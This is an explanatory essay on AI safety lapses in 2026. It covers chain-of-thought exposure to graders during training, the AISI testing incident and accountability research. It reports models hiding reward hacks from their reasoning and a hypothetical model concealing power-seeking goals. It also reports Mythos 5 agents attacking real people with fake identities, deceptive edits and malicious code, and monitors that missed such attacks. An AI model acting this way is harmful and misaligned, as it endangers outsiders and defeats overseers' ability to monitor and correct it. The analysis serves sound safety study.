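In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic reported that a technical error gave the scoring code access to the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

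Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, and its test results don't settle the question. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it solved them just as well, so it was not relying on a private meaning in its wording. But this test would not show whether the model had left something out of its written reasoning. In another test, models try to complete a secret side task unnoticed, and the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed to this increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. Opus 4.6 had the same error, and if it was one of the previous models in that comparison, it scored about 0% despite the error.

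OpenAI's disclosure came later and covered several released models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines it in detail. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft. During part of the training, AI graders could read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. OpenAI found this after building a system to detect such errors automatically and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

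Google made this error in a small training run that was not part of any released model, and measured a large effect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

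If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80. Although the problem had grown by about a quarter, anyone who searched the reasoning for hacking words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

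Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This is good evidence that the exposure caused the drop in mentions, because a drop caused by training in general should have appeared in both runs. It is weaker evidence about the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

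Google's result shows that this kind of error can do serious damage, but we can't infer that it did at OpenAI or Anthropic. A penalty for shortcuts directly affects what a model writes about shortcuts. If a grader checks something else, such as whether a spreadsheet is correct, its scores might not depend on most of the reasoning, even if it receives all of it.

### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

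The review sets out four pieces of evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Each of them makes some kinds of damage unlikely and leaves others open.

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning | The graders reacted strongly or often to the reasoning | A reaction in about 1% of episodes or fewer |
| The monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training | The reasoning became much less informative in general | Changes in behaviour that the score does not cover |
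| OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error, and the score was unaffected | The error lowered this model's score | The same changes, and any effect on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI did not retrain |
| In separate experiments, similar pressure did not change various properties of the reasoning | The error changed those properties substantially | Properties that change under less pressure |

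The grader comparison has limited precision because graders are inconsistent even without access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that graders with access agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. The reviewer thinks slightly different instructions alone could plausibly cause disagreement in 3% of cases. If so, an effect of access on the score in another 1% of cases would go undetected.

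The reviewer asked how much the scores differed as well as how often, which would help to know. OpenAI could take the average difference that access to the reasoning made to scores and divide it by the normal spread of scores during training. That ratio would show how much of the reward depended on the reasoning, and so how much pressure training put on it.

The monitorability score comes from a set of tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe. Some of these tests are small counterfactual experiments. Researchers run a model on the same problem 30 times with a change intended to produce a certain behaviour, and 30 times without it. The estimated effect of the change is

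$$\widehat{TE}=\hat p_1-\hat p_0$$

where $\hat p_1$ is the share of runs that show the behaviour with the change and $\hat p_0$ the share without it. The score then depends on how well a monitor can spot the behaviour that the change produced.

With so few runs per problem, chance can look like an effect. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs in both conditions, the measured difference on one problem will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. This once misled OpenAI's researchers. In a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming), monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the model was rarely sandbagging by then and the monitor was failing to find intent in ordinary mistakes. After Guan and colleagues filtered out such cases, too few problems remained from about step 600 onwards to report a score, so the test can't show whether monitorability declined over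 those steps.

A steady score in tests that work is evidence that monitorability has not fallen. This fits the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that introduced the score, that reinforcement learning does not materially reduce monitorability at current scale. But that finding concerns training in general, and a grader that reads the reasoning adds a pressure that ordinary training is supposed to lack.

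### A change that the tests would not detect

The reviewer describes a scenario that is consistent with everything OpenAI published. In it, GPT-5.4 Thinking has a misaligned goal of gaining power and mentions it in 0.1% of the affected episodes. The grader gives those episodes a worse score and otherwise ignores the reasoning. During training, the model stops mentioning the goal but still has it. The grader comparison would look normal, because a difference in 0.1% of episodes is far too small to see. The monitorability score would also stay the same, because the rest of the reasoning hasn't changed.

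In this scenario the grader penalises a mention in 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, which is 1.5e-5, or 15 in a million. The review misprints the product as 1.5e-4, which overstates the pressure tenfold.

Fifteen in a million may be enough, because these training runs are so large. As a rough guess, the reviewer allows for ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the whole run. If the reasoning affected the score in 1% of the episodes that the faulty grader handled, which the grader comparison can't rule out, then up to 1.5 billion tokens were affected. In the hidden-goal scenario, it would be about 150 million. The reviewer thinks the larger amount plausibly exceeds the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability breaks down. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check this.

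The comparison also assumes that weak pressure on many episodes has as much effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer episodes. The reviewer bases this assumption on how simple training algorithms behave and knows of no strong evidence against it, but companies that train such models probably know more.

OpenAI's separate experiments address the question of dose directly, since all but one involved more affected samples than any released model. The reviewer finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a rare remark about goals might disappear much sooner than a general tone, so the reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the one that matters.

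Failing to find harm is evidence against it whenever a test would probably have found it. Some invented numbers show how much evidence like OpenAI's can establish. Before seeing any results, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the error did broad damage, a 4% chance that it suppressed one rare kind of remark, and a 76% chance that it did nothing. The tests would look normal only 5% of the time if the damage were broad, and 95% of the time in the other two cases. After normal results, the chance of broad damage falls to about 1%, but the chance of the narrow effect rises slightly, to about 5%. The total chance of harm has fallen by about three-quarters, and most of what remains is the narrow effect, which the tests could not detect.

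The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing these models that news of the error would otherwise have caused. Separately, the reviewer guesses there is a 3% chance that the error taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things, and OpenAI's evidence does little to reduce that chance. Both figures are one person's judgment, and the review puts a question mark after the 3%. They are still more useful than a verdict of "no clear effect", because they show how much doubt remains and what it is about.

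There are reasons to think the 3% is not too low. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They or their automated monitors may have read enough transcripts to notice if mentions of power-seeking appeared in one in a thousand affected episodes. Even if the scenario were true, the reviewer expects the reasoning would still reveal most attempts at harmful actions. Researchers would mainly lose an early warning about the model's goals, which they could have used to correct the model. Later models trained on its output might also inherit the problem.

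The strength of OpenAI's case depends on how far one trusts the company. The reviewer finds the case very reasonable if the undisclosed facts favour OpenAI, somewhat weaker if one relies only on published evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that the company chose what to report. OpenAI would probably fail under a burden of proof like the one in *Chapman*, where the state had to prove an error harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, because a 3% chance of a serious hidden effect is arguably a reasonable doubt. Critics would also fail if they had to prove that the error did damage.

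### Running the training again

OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error. This is close to holding a trial again with the same jurors but without the confession, which no appeals court can do.

If ordinary training made the reasoning easier to monitor while the error made it harder, the score could stay level even though the error had an effect. Retraining without the error would reveal that effect, because the second run would end with a higher score. OpenAI found no such difference for GPT-5.4 Instant. It did not do a second run for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this possibility remains open for that model, although nothing in the review suggests that it happened.

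Training involves chance, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models, and a developer would need several reruns to know how much variation to expect. The developer would also see only the differences they measure. If the monitorability score can't detect the loss of a rare remark about goals, comparing the original and retrained models' scores won't reveal that loss. The developer would have to compare how often the two models make such remarks, which takes many transcripts when the rate is one in a thousand.

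Someone also has to decide how far back the rerun should go. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. If some of the transcripts came from Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, repeating only the last stage of Mythos Preview's training would leave traces of the same error in both versions, and the comparison would show no difference because the baseline was wrong.

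Full retraining is probably more valuable as a repair than as a test. A company that has paid for it has a model without the error and could release that one, much as the court in *Payne* had the order rewritten. But retraining a large model can be extremely expensive. If the company only wants to know what an error of this type does, small paired runs like Google's are much cheaper, provided that small models respond as large ones do.

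Even rerunning the training without the errors would not produce a model with fully reliable reasoning. Redwood's reviewer thinks two other causes may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Models learn from the output of earlier models whose reasoning may already be flawed, and training that rewards a certain style of answer can spill over into the reasoning. Later research supports part of this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over what their reasoning contains, and that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models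 monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A further loss may matter more when a safeguard is already weakening, because less of it is left. So if the effects add up, a defender of the companies would be wrong to argue that the errors made little difference because the reasoning was becoming less reliable anyway.

### The same mistake again

Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic does not depend on whether the error changed any model. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents. With Opus 4, graders saw the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. With Opus 4.6, a technical error affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and Anthropic noticed and disclosed it. But the larger error, which accounts for the 8%, had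 also affected Opus 4.6, and it later affected Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The paper argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding the small error, and that the recurrence shows those procedures were unreliable. Its main concern is future models. A developer of much more dangerous systems will have to get many similar details right, such as keeping its safety tests out of the training data and making sure that no important activity goes unmonitored. AI systems will do more of the work, and people will have less time to check each part of it. A company that can't reliably keep reasoning away from its graders may fail at these tasks too, which would make its safety assessments hard to trust.

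This standard judges the process rather than the outcome, on the grounds that a lapse is evidence about the risk of future lapses. By that reasoning, even proof that Mythos Preview was unharmed would not have answered the criticism.

The best defense of Anthropic comes from Redwood itself, which notes that Anthropic did not rely much on reading the model's reasoning when it argued that Mythos Preview was safe to use. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general, so protecting the reasoning was not one of its top priorities. Redwood does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and the company may be more careful with the safeguards it depends on.

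The reply weakens the inference from these errors to everything else Anthropic does, but it is incomplete, because Anthropic's report does use the model's reasoning in one argument, though not in the main part of its case. Anthropic expects that the model is not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic that doesn't appear legibly in the text, and takes this as a fairly strong reason to believe that the model is worse at covert tasks than at open ones. Anthropic also concedes that the error may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, so the error affects this argument.

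Anthropic still largely accepted the criticism of its procedures. In effect, it defended itself under an outcome standard, judging that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant safety risks for a model at this level. But it conceded the point under a process standard, adding that the errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

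Redwood's case is strongest on how little work prevention would have taken. Redwood suggests that someone could have read exactly what the graders received in 100 random episodes. At an error rate of 8%, about eight of those episodes would be faulty, and the chance that none would be is about 1 in 4,000. The reader would still have had to know that graders weren't supposed to see the reasoning. Redwood guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable checking process would have taken a couple of weeks. It acknowledges that this is speculation about a company it can't see into, but the estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor before prevention cost more than retraining a model.

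A random sample of 100 episodes would have had only a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, which affected 0.01% of episodes. A 95% chance would have required sampling about 30,000. For rare errors, the authors propose an automatic check in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and sees whether the score changes. This is also a counterfactual test, but it is much easier than retraining because the developer has the grader and can rerun it as often as it likes. The authors also recommend that some audits focus on the end of training, where a few episodes may have more influence.

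In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. OpenAI later disclosed that it had not entirely done so. The praise was reasonable given what outsiders knew, but the absence of reported errors was weak evidence because OpenAI had not yet run the scan that found them. A developer that reports no exposed reasoning may have better procedures than Anthropic, or it may not have checked for such errors.

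## The AI Security Institute's testing incident of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. In July 2026, some of the AI agents it was testing attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no resulting harm, but it treated the attacks as a serious incident and published an account within about a week of discovering them.

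According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models and two networks. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about a fifth.

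In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that later agents found and used.

The activity went on from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. That response was fast, but the alert came about three days after the activity started, because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents. The general monitoring might have missed the data transfer altogether if the agent had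 used an ordinary connection.

The quick response may not have ended the worst attack either. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process, which ended the run. AISI presumably set that limit to control the length of the test, not to protect people outside it.

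### Who prevented the harm

The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI wrote that some of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them.

It is hard to say how close the incident came to causing harm. According to XenoSpectrum, an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, and the agent then called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to restore the code. The warning changed the outcome only if the maintainer would otherwise have missed the problem, in which case the project was safe only because someone else happened to look. Deciding who prevented the harm requires the same kind of counterfactual test as deciding who caused it.

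Code review was a planned safeguard of the software project, not of AISI. The agent picked the project itself, and AISI didn't know in advance which one it would target. AISI hadn't warned the maintainer and had no way to check how carefully the maintainer read proposed changes. The agent might have picked a project whose maintainer approved most changes after a quick look, and the study of 400 code reviewers suggests that this habit is common enough to worry about.

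The strangers' vigilance made harm less likely, so it should count in an estimate of how likely harm was, but not in a judgment of AISI's precautions. If a factory leaks gas and a passer-by smells it and calls the fire brigade, the passer-by has made the town safer, but the factory's leak detection is no better. The strangers also spent their own time on the problem and faced a risk they had never agreed to.

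One of AISI's planned safeguards, the sandbox isolating agents from its other systems, did hold. But AISI reported that no agent had tried to break out, so the incident is little evidence of how well the sandbox would have resisted an attempt. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic later examined eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that in six of them the model had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. Both findings can be true if that computer was inside the sandbox, but the password guessing suggests that the agents respected boundaries less than the August account implied.

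### What each standard counts

Under an outcome standard, AISI's lapses mattered little or not at all. If AISI had watched the agents live and blocked them, the software project would have ended up without malicious code, as it did anyway.

The "almost" depends on what counts as part of the outcome. AISI acknowledged that some actions had a limited real-world effect. GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help remove what the agents left behind, and several people spent time dealing with the agents' lies. There could also be harm that nobody has found, since AISI said in August only that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In October AISI (2026) wrote more firmly that no harm had occurred, but called the event "still a serious incident".

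A process standard needs a list of required checks, but it doesn't need an answer to any of this. AISI pointed out that evaluators commonly give agents internet access and switch off the filters. If common practice is the baseline, AISI's clearest mistake was that some of its instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, which made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. But some agents went beyond the test even with correct instructions, so fixing the instructions would not have been enough to keep every agent within it.

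AISI held itself to a stricter standard than common practice. It conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It already had finer network controls in its other evaluations, which is good evidence that a safer arrangement was feasible. By this standard, failing to restrict the agents' internet access and failing to watch them were both lapses in their own right.

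The risk standard requires an estimate of how much more likely harm was without live monitoring. Some invented numbers show what the estimate would depend on. Suppose agents made five serious attempts, and strangers had a 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeded is

$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$$

If a live monitor would have blocked 80% of attempts before any stranger saw them, each attempt would have had a 2% chance of success, and the total chance would have fallen to about 10%. The missing monitor therefore added about 31 percentage points. If strangers stop 99% of attempts, it added only about 4 points.

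The result depends heavily on how reliable the strangers were, which AISI could not have known in advance. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but a maintainer who has just seen one malicious change will be more suspicious of the next, so repeated attempts on the same person are less dangerous than calculated. An agent that approaches many people, however, can keep going until it finds a careless one.

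### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's follow-up, which replayed the incident with changes to what the agent knew. During long tasks, an agent's earlier work is condensed into a summary from which it continues. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to its actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

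In the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To test whether the attack was a misunderstanding that clearer information would have prevented, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the agent was on the real internet. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays.

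When asked, and with about four clarifications, the model correctly concluded more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence about its origin in training is indirect.

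AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave the rest of the internet alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. This omission probably made a large difference. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, on top of the 16 clarifications, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The replays also began when the agent was about to submit the code. The prohibition was in a summary of past work, while instructions about scope would usually be in the task itself. An instruction at the start might have worked better, but a safeguard that failed even occasionally in this test is a poor substitute for one that blocks the action.

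To find out whether the behaviour was limited to this incident, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which agents had a chance to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The exercises began after several failed attempts at the permitted task, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary tests.

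When Mythos 5 did no damage in these exercises, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. Mythos 5.1 and other newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A standard based on outcomes counts both kinds of run as harmless, even though only the first kind would become dangerous if the obstacle were removed.

The newer models had lower attack rates, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it is unclear how much they have improved. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the lower rates to better training. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. Test awareness and better training could both be part of the explanation, but an evaluator who relaxed its controls because newer models behave well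 in simulations would be relying on better training, the less certain of the two.

### A similar attack that reached its victims

Although the attack failed, Anthropic did not excuse the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the case about as serious as another incident involving the same model in which the attack succeeded.

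That other incident happened during a hacking exercise that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Under an outcome standard, this is far worse than the AISI case. Anthropic evidently based its comparison on the model's behaviour, which was similar in both cases.

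The comparison also helps show how much AISI owed to luck. In both cases, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code to strangers through public software. One attempt reached a careful maintainer, but in the other case nobody stopped the package before 15 systems had installed it. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that evaluators cannot count on strangers to catch these attacks.

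Luck can also be mistaken for good judgment by a model. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into other people's accounts, realised that they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model continued attacking in most of the reruns, and the company concluded that the stop may have been a "lucky outcome". Someone who had only the original record would probably have given the model too much credit for stopping.

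AISI had no live monitor. Anthropic checked whether monitors would have caught its own incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. That reasoning was fully visible and the model discussed the attack openly, so this failure is separate from the training errors that may teach models to leave things out of their reasoning.

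Given these results, a good live monitor would probably have stopped AISI's agents much earlier. The results are weaker evidence about the monitor AISI would have installed in July, because Anthropic built and tested its monitors after learning what had gone wrong. The filters AISI had switched off might also have helped. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a more widely sold version of the model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But AISI couldn't have left such filters on without giving up the measurement it wanted, so the fairer comparison is with a test that had better network controls and no filters.

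AISI is in an awkward position because it is investigating its own lapse. In August it said it intended to arrange an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and by October it was sharing transcripts for the review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reviewed a different case, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents as well, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question. Such wide access is valuable because an organisation that selects the transcripts can influence which lapses a reviewer finds.

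### What a reporting rule would cover

The Record reports that this series of incidents has raised questions about disclosure standards. A rule that requires organisations to report incidents has to define an incident, and the usual choices are that an AI system has caused harm, that it has created a serious danger, or that a particular safeguard has failed.

For comparison, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems by outsiders. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR called both incidents "near-misses" and spent more on security as a result. The attackers were not AI agents under test, but the incidents show how much the definitions can differ in practice.

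| Event | Reportable if the rule requires actual harm? | Reportable if the rule requires serious danger? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents attack strangers, who stop them | No, unless wasted time and deception count | Yes |
| Mythos 5's package reaches 15 outside systems | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves use up METR's credit | Yes, unless the rule exempts small losses | Probably not |
| Attackers fail to reach METR's internal data | No | Depends on what they could have reached |

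A harm-based rule can therefore include incidents that a danger-based rule would exclude, while missing more dangerous ones. It could require a report about some stolen credit but not about an agent that spent days trying to plant malicious code. Raising the threshold to *serious* harm would exclude the theft but still not cover the AISI case.

Under a danger-based rule, an organisation in AISI's position could argue that the danger was small because maintainers usually catch malicious code. To prevent this, the rule could require organisations to assess the danger as if no outsider had intervened. An organisation could still count its own safeguards, provided it had tested them. AISI's incident would then be clearly reportable, while an attack that AISI's own network controls had blocked might not be.

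The simplest rule to apply would be a process-based one, such as a duty to report whenever an AI agent acts against an outside system without permission. AISI's staff found the malicious code change soon after the alert, so they could have filed a report on the first day, before anyone knew whether there had been harm. But the rule would also cover trivial cases, such as an agent that makes a few unwanted requests to a website.

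The rule also has to say who must report. Anthropic had trained the model, AISI was running it, and GitHub hosted the project under attack. A duty that applied only to developers would not have covered AISI, which had the logs and discovered the attack. Neither would a duty that applied only to products on the market, because AISI was testing the models in a configuration that nobody can buy. It seems best to put the duty on whoever is operating the system, since they are usually the first to know, and to require them to tell the developer, who can change the model.

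### For and against reporting harmless lapses

The main argument for requiring these reports is that they contain most of the information. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions and no harm, so a rule that required reports only of harm would have produced no report. Yet the incident led AISI to introduce live monitoring, require a justification for internet access, and check that its tasks are solvable. Anthropic learned from its own incidents that its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. It has since added a test with no permitted solution.

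Disclosures may also lead other organisations to look for the same problem. By late August, METR had done an initial search of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

There is less evidence that disclosures prevent incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI published a disclosure that AISI later compared with its own case. AISI's agents began attacking people four days after that disclosure, which left very little time to redesign a test, so the timing doesn't show that disclosure fails. The clearest benefit so far is that organisations have changed their procedures, and it is too early to tell how many incidents those changes have prevented.

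If reporting is voluntary, an organisation that discloses its near misses can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. A legal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage, but it would be hard to enforce, because a harmless lapse leaves no victim to complain and often shows up only in the organisation's own logs. An organisation that never reads its logs would have nothing to report, and if reports led to penalties, it would have a good reason not to read them. A duty to report probably needs to come with a duty to search the logs and some protection for those who report promptly.

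Finding incidents in transcripts is difficult. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned 481 million. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review, which found no other case as serious as the four. The flags marked signs of internet access, so they are not a count of near misses. But their number suggests that a loosely worded reporting duty could overwhelm a regulator. A threshold based on danger would reduce the number of reports but lead to more argument about what counts as dangerous.

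Early reports may also be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that they were attacking simulated targets. In September it withdrew this description after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The risk of such errors is a good reason to report the facts first and analyse the causes later. AISI did roughly this. In August it published an account of what had happened, and in October it published its investigation of the model's reasoning.

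Detailed reports can also help attackers or expose the people who were targeted. AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers read the unredacted transcripts. A regulator could likewise receive the full details in confidence and publish a summary, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to notice what matters.

Reports of near misses can make people more comfortable with a risk, as they did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. The sentence "No harm occurred" is the most likely to have that effect. A useful report would identify which safeguard prevented the harm, who was responsible for that safeguard, and whether anyone had tested it beforehand. For the malicious code in AISI's worst run, the safeguard was code review by a stranger. The open-source project was responsible for that review, and AISI had not tested it.

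## Accountability for outcomes and for process: experiments, incentives and combined failures

A standard for judging lapses also changes how people work, because they know in advance what they will have to answer for. Psychologists call it *outcome accountability* when people answer for their results, and *process accountability* when they answer for how they did the job. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014) that most workplaces combine the two.

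### Judging a decision after seeing the result

Process accountability works as intended only if evaluators can judge the process without being swayed by the result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew the same odds as the physician, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

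Each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. Even so, the students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in only 9%. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results should affect the ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had given successes higher ratings on average.

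Twenty students is a very small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a 2023 replication, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that results affected the ratings.

In a later experiment, 40 people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. One man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. His choice scored 15.1 on average if the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if it would have paid. So people also judged a choice by what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, an investigator who applies a but-for test and finds that a warning would have saved a customer's data may think the reviewer who missed the problem was more careless, although the test doesn't measure how careful the reviewer was.

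Baron and Hershey accept that results can be evidence about a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a reason to hide it. A serious data leak is therefore a good reason to examine how someone reviewed the code. Once the logs show what the reviewer saw and did, the leak adds little evidence about the quality of the review. A company could ask someone who hasn't heard about the leak to grade the review.

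### Does accountability improve judgment?

Early laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge the attitudes of others. Some participants expected an interview about how they had reached their judgments, while others could earn a bonus for accuracy. According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things people called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. But it also led people to use more irrelevant information, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) note in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

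Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability gives people a reason to be accurate without telling them how, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Patil and colleagues offer explanations for the laboratory results that are less favorable to process accountability. An interview may make participants feel respected in a way that a bonus does not. Participants also seldom knew which procedure the interviewer preferred, so they had to think broadly, whereas employees usually know the approved procedure and can simply follow it.

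The advantage also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgments on relatively simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit on either kind of task. In their complex task, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous a bug was from its legs, antennae, wings and spots. Some had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgments, which made them less confident in those judgments but no more accurate.

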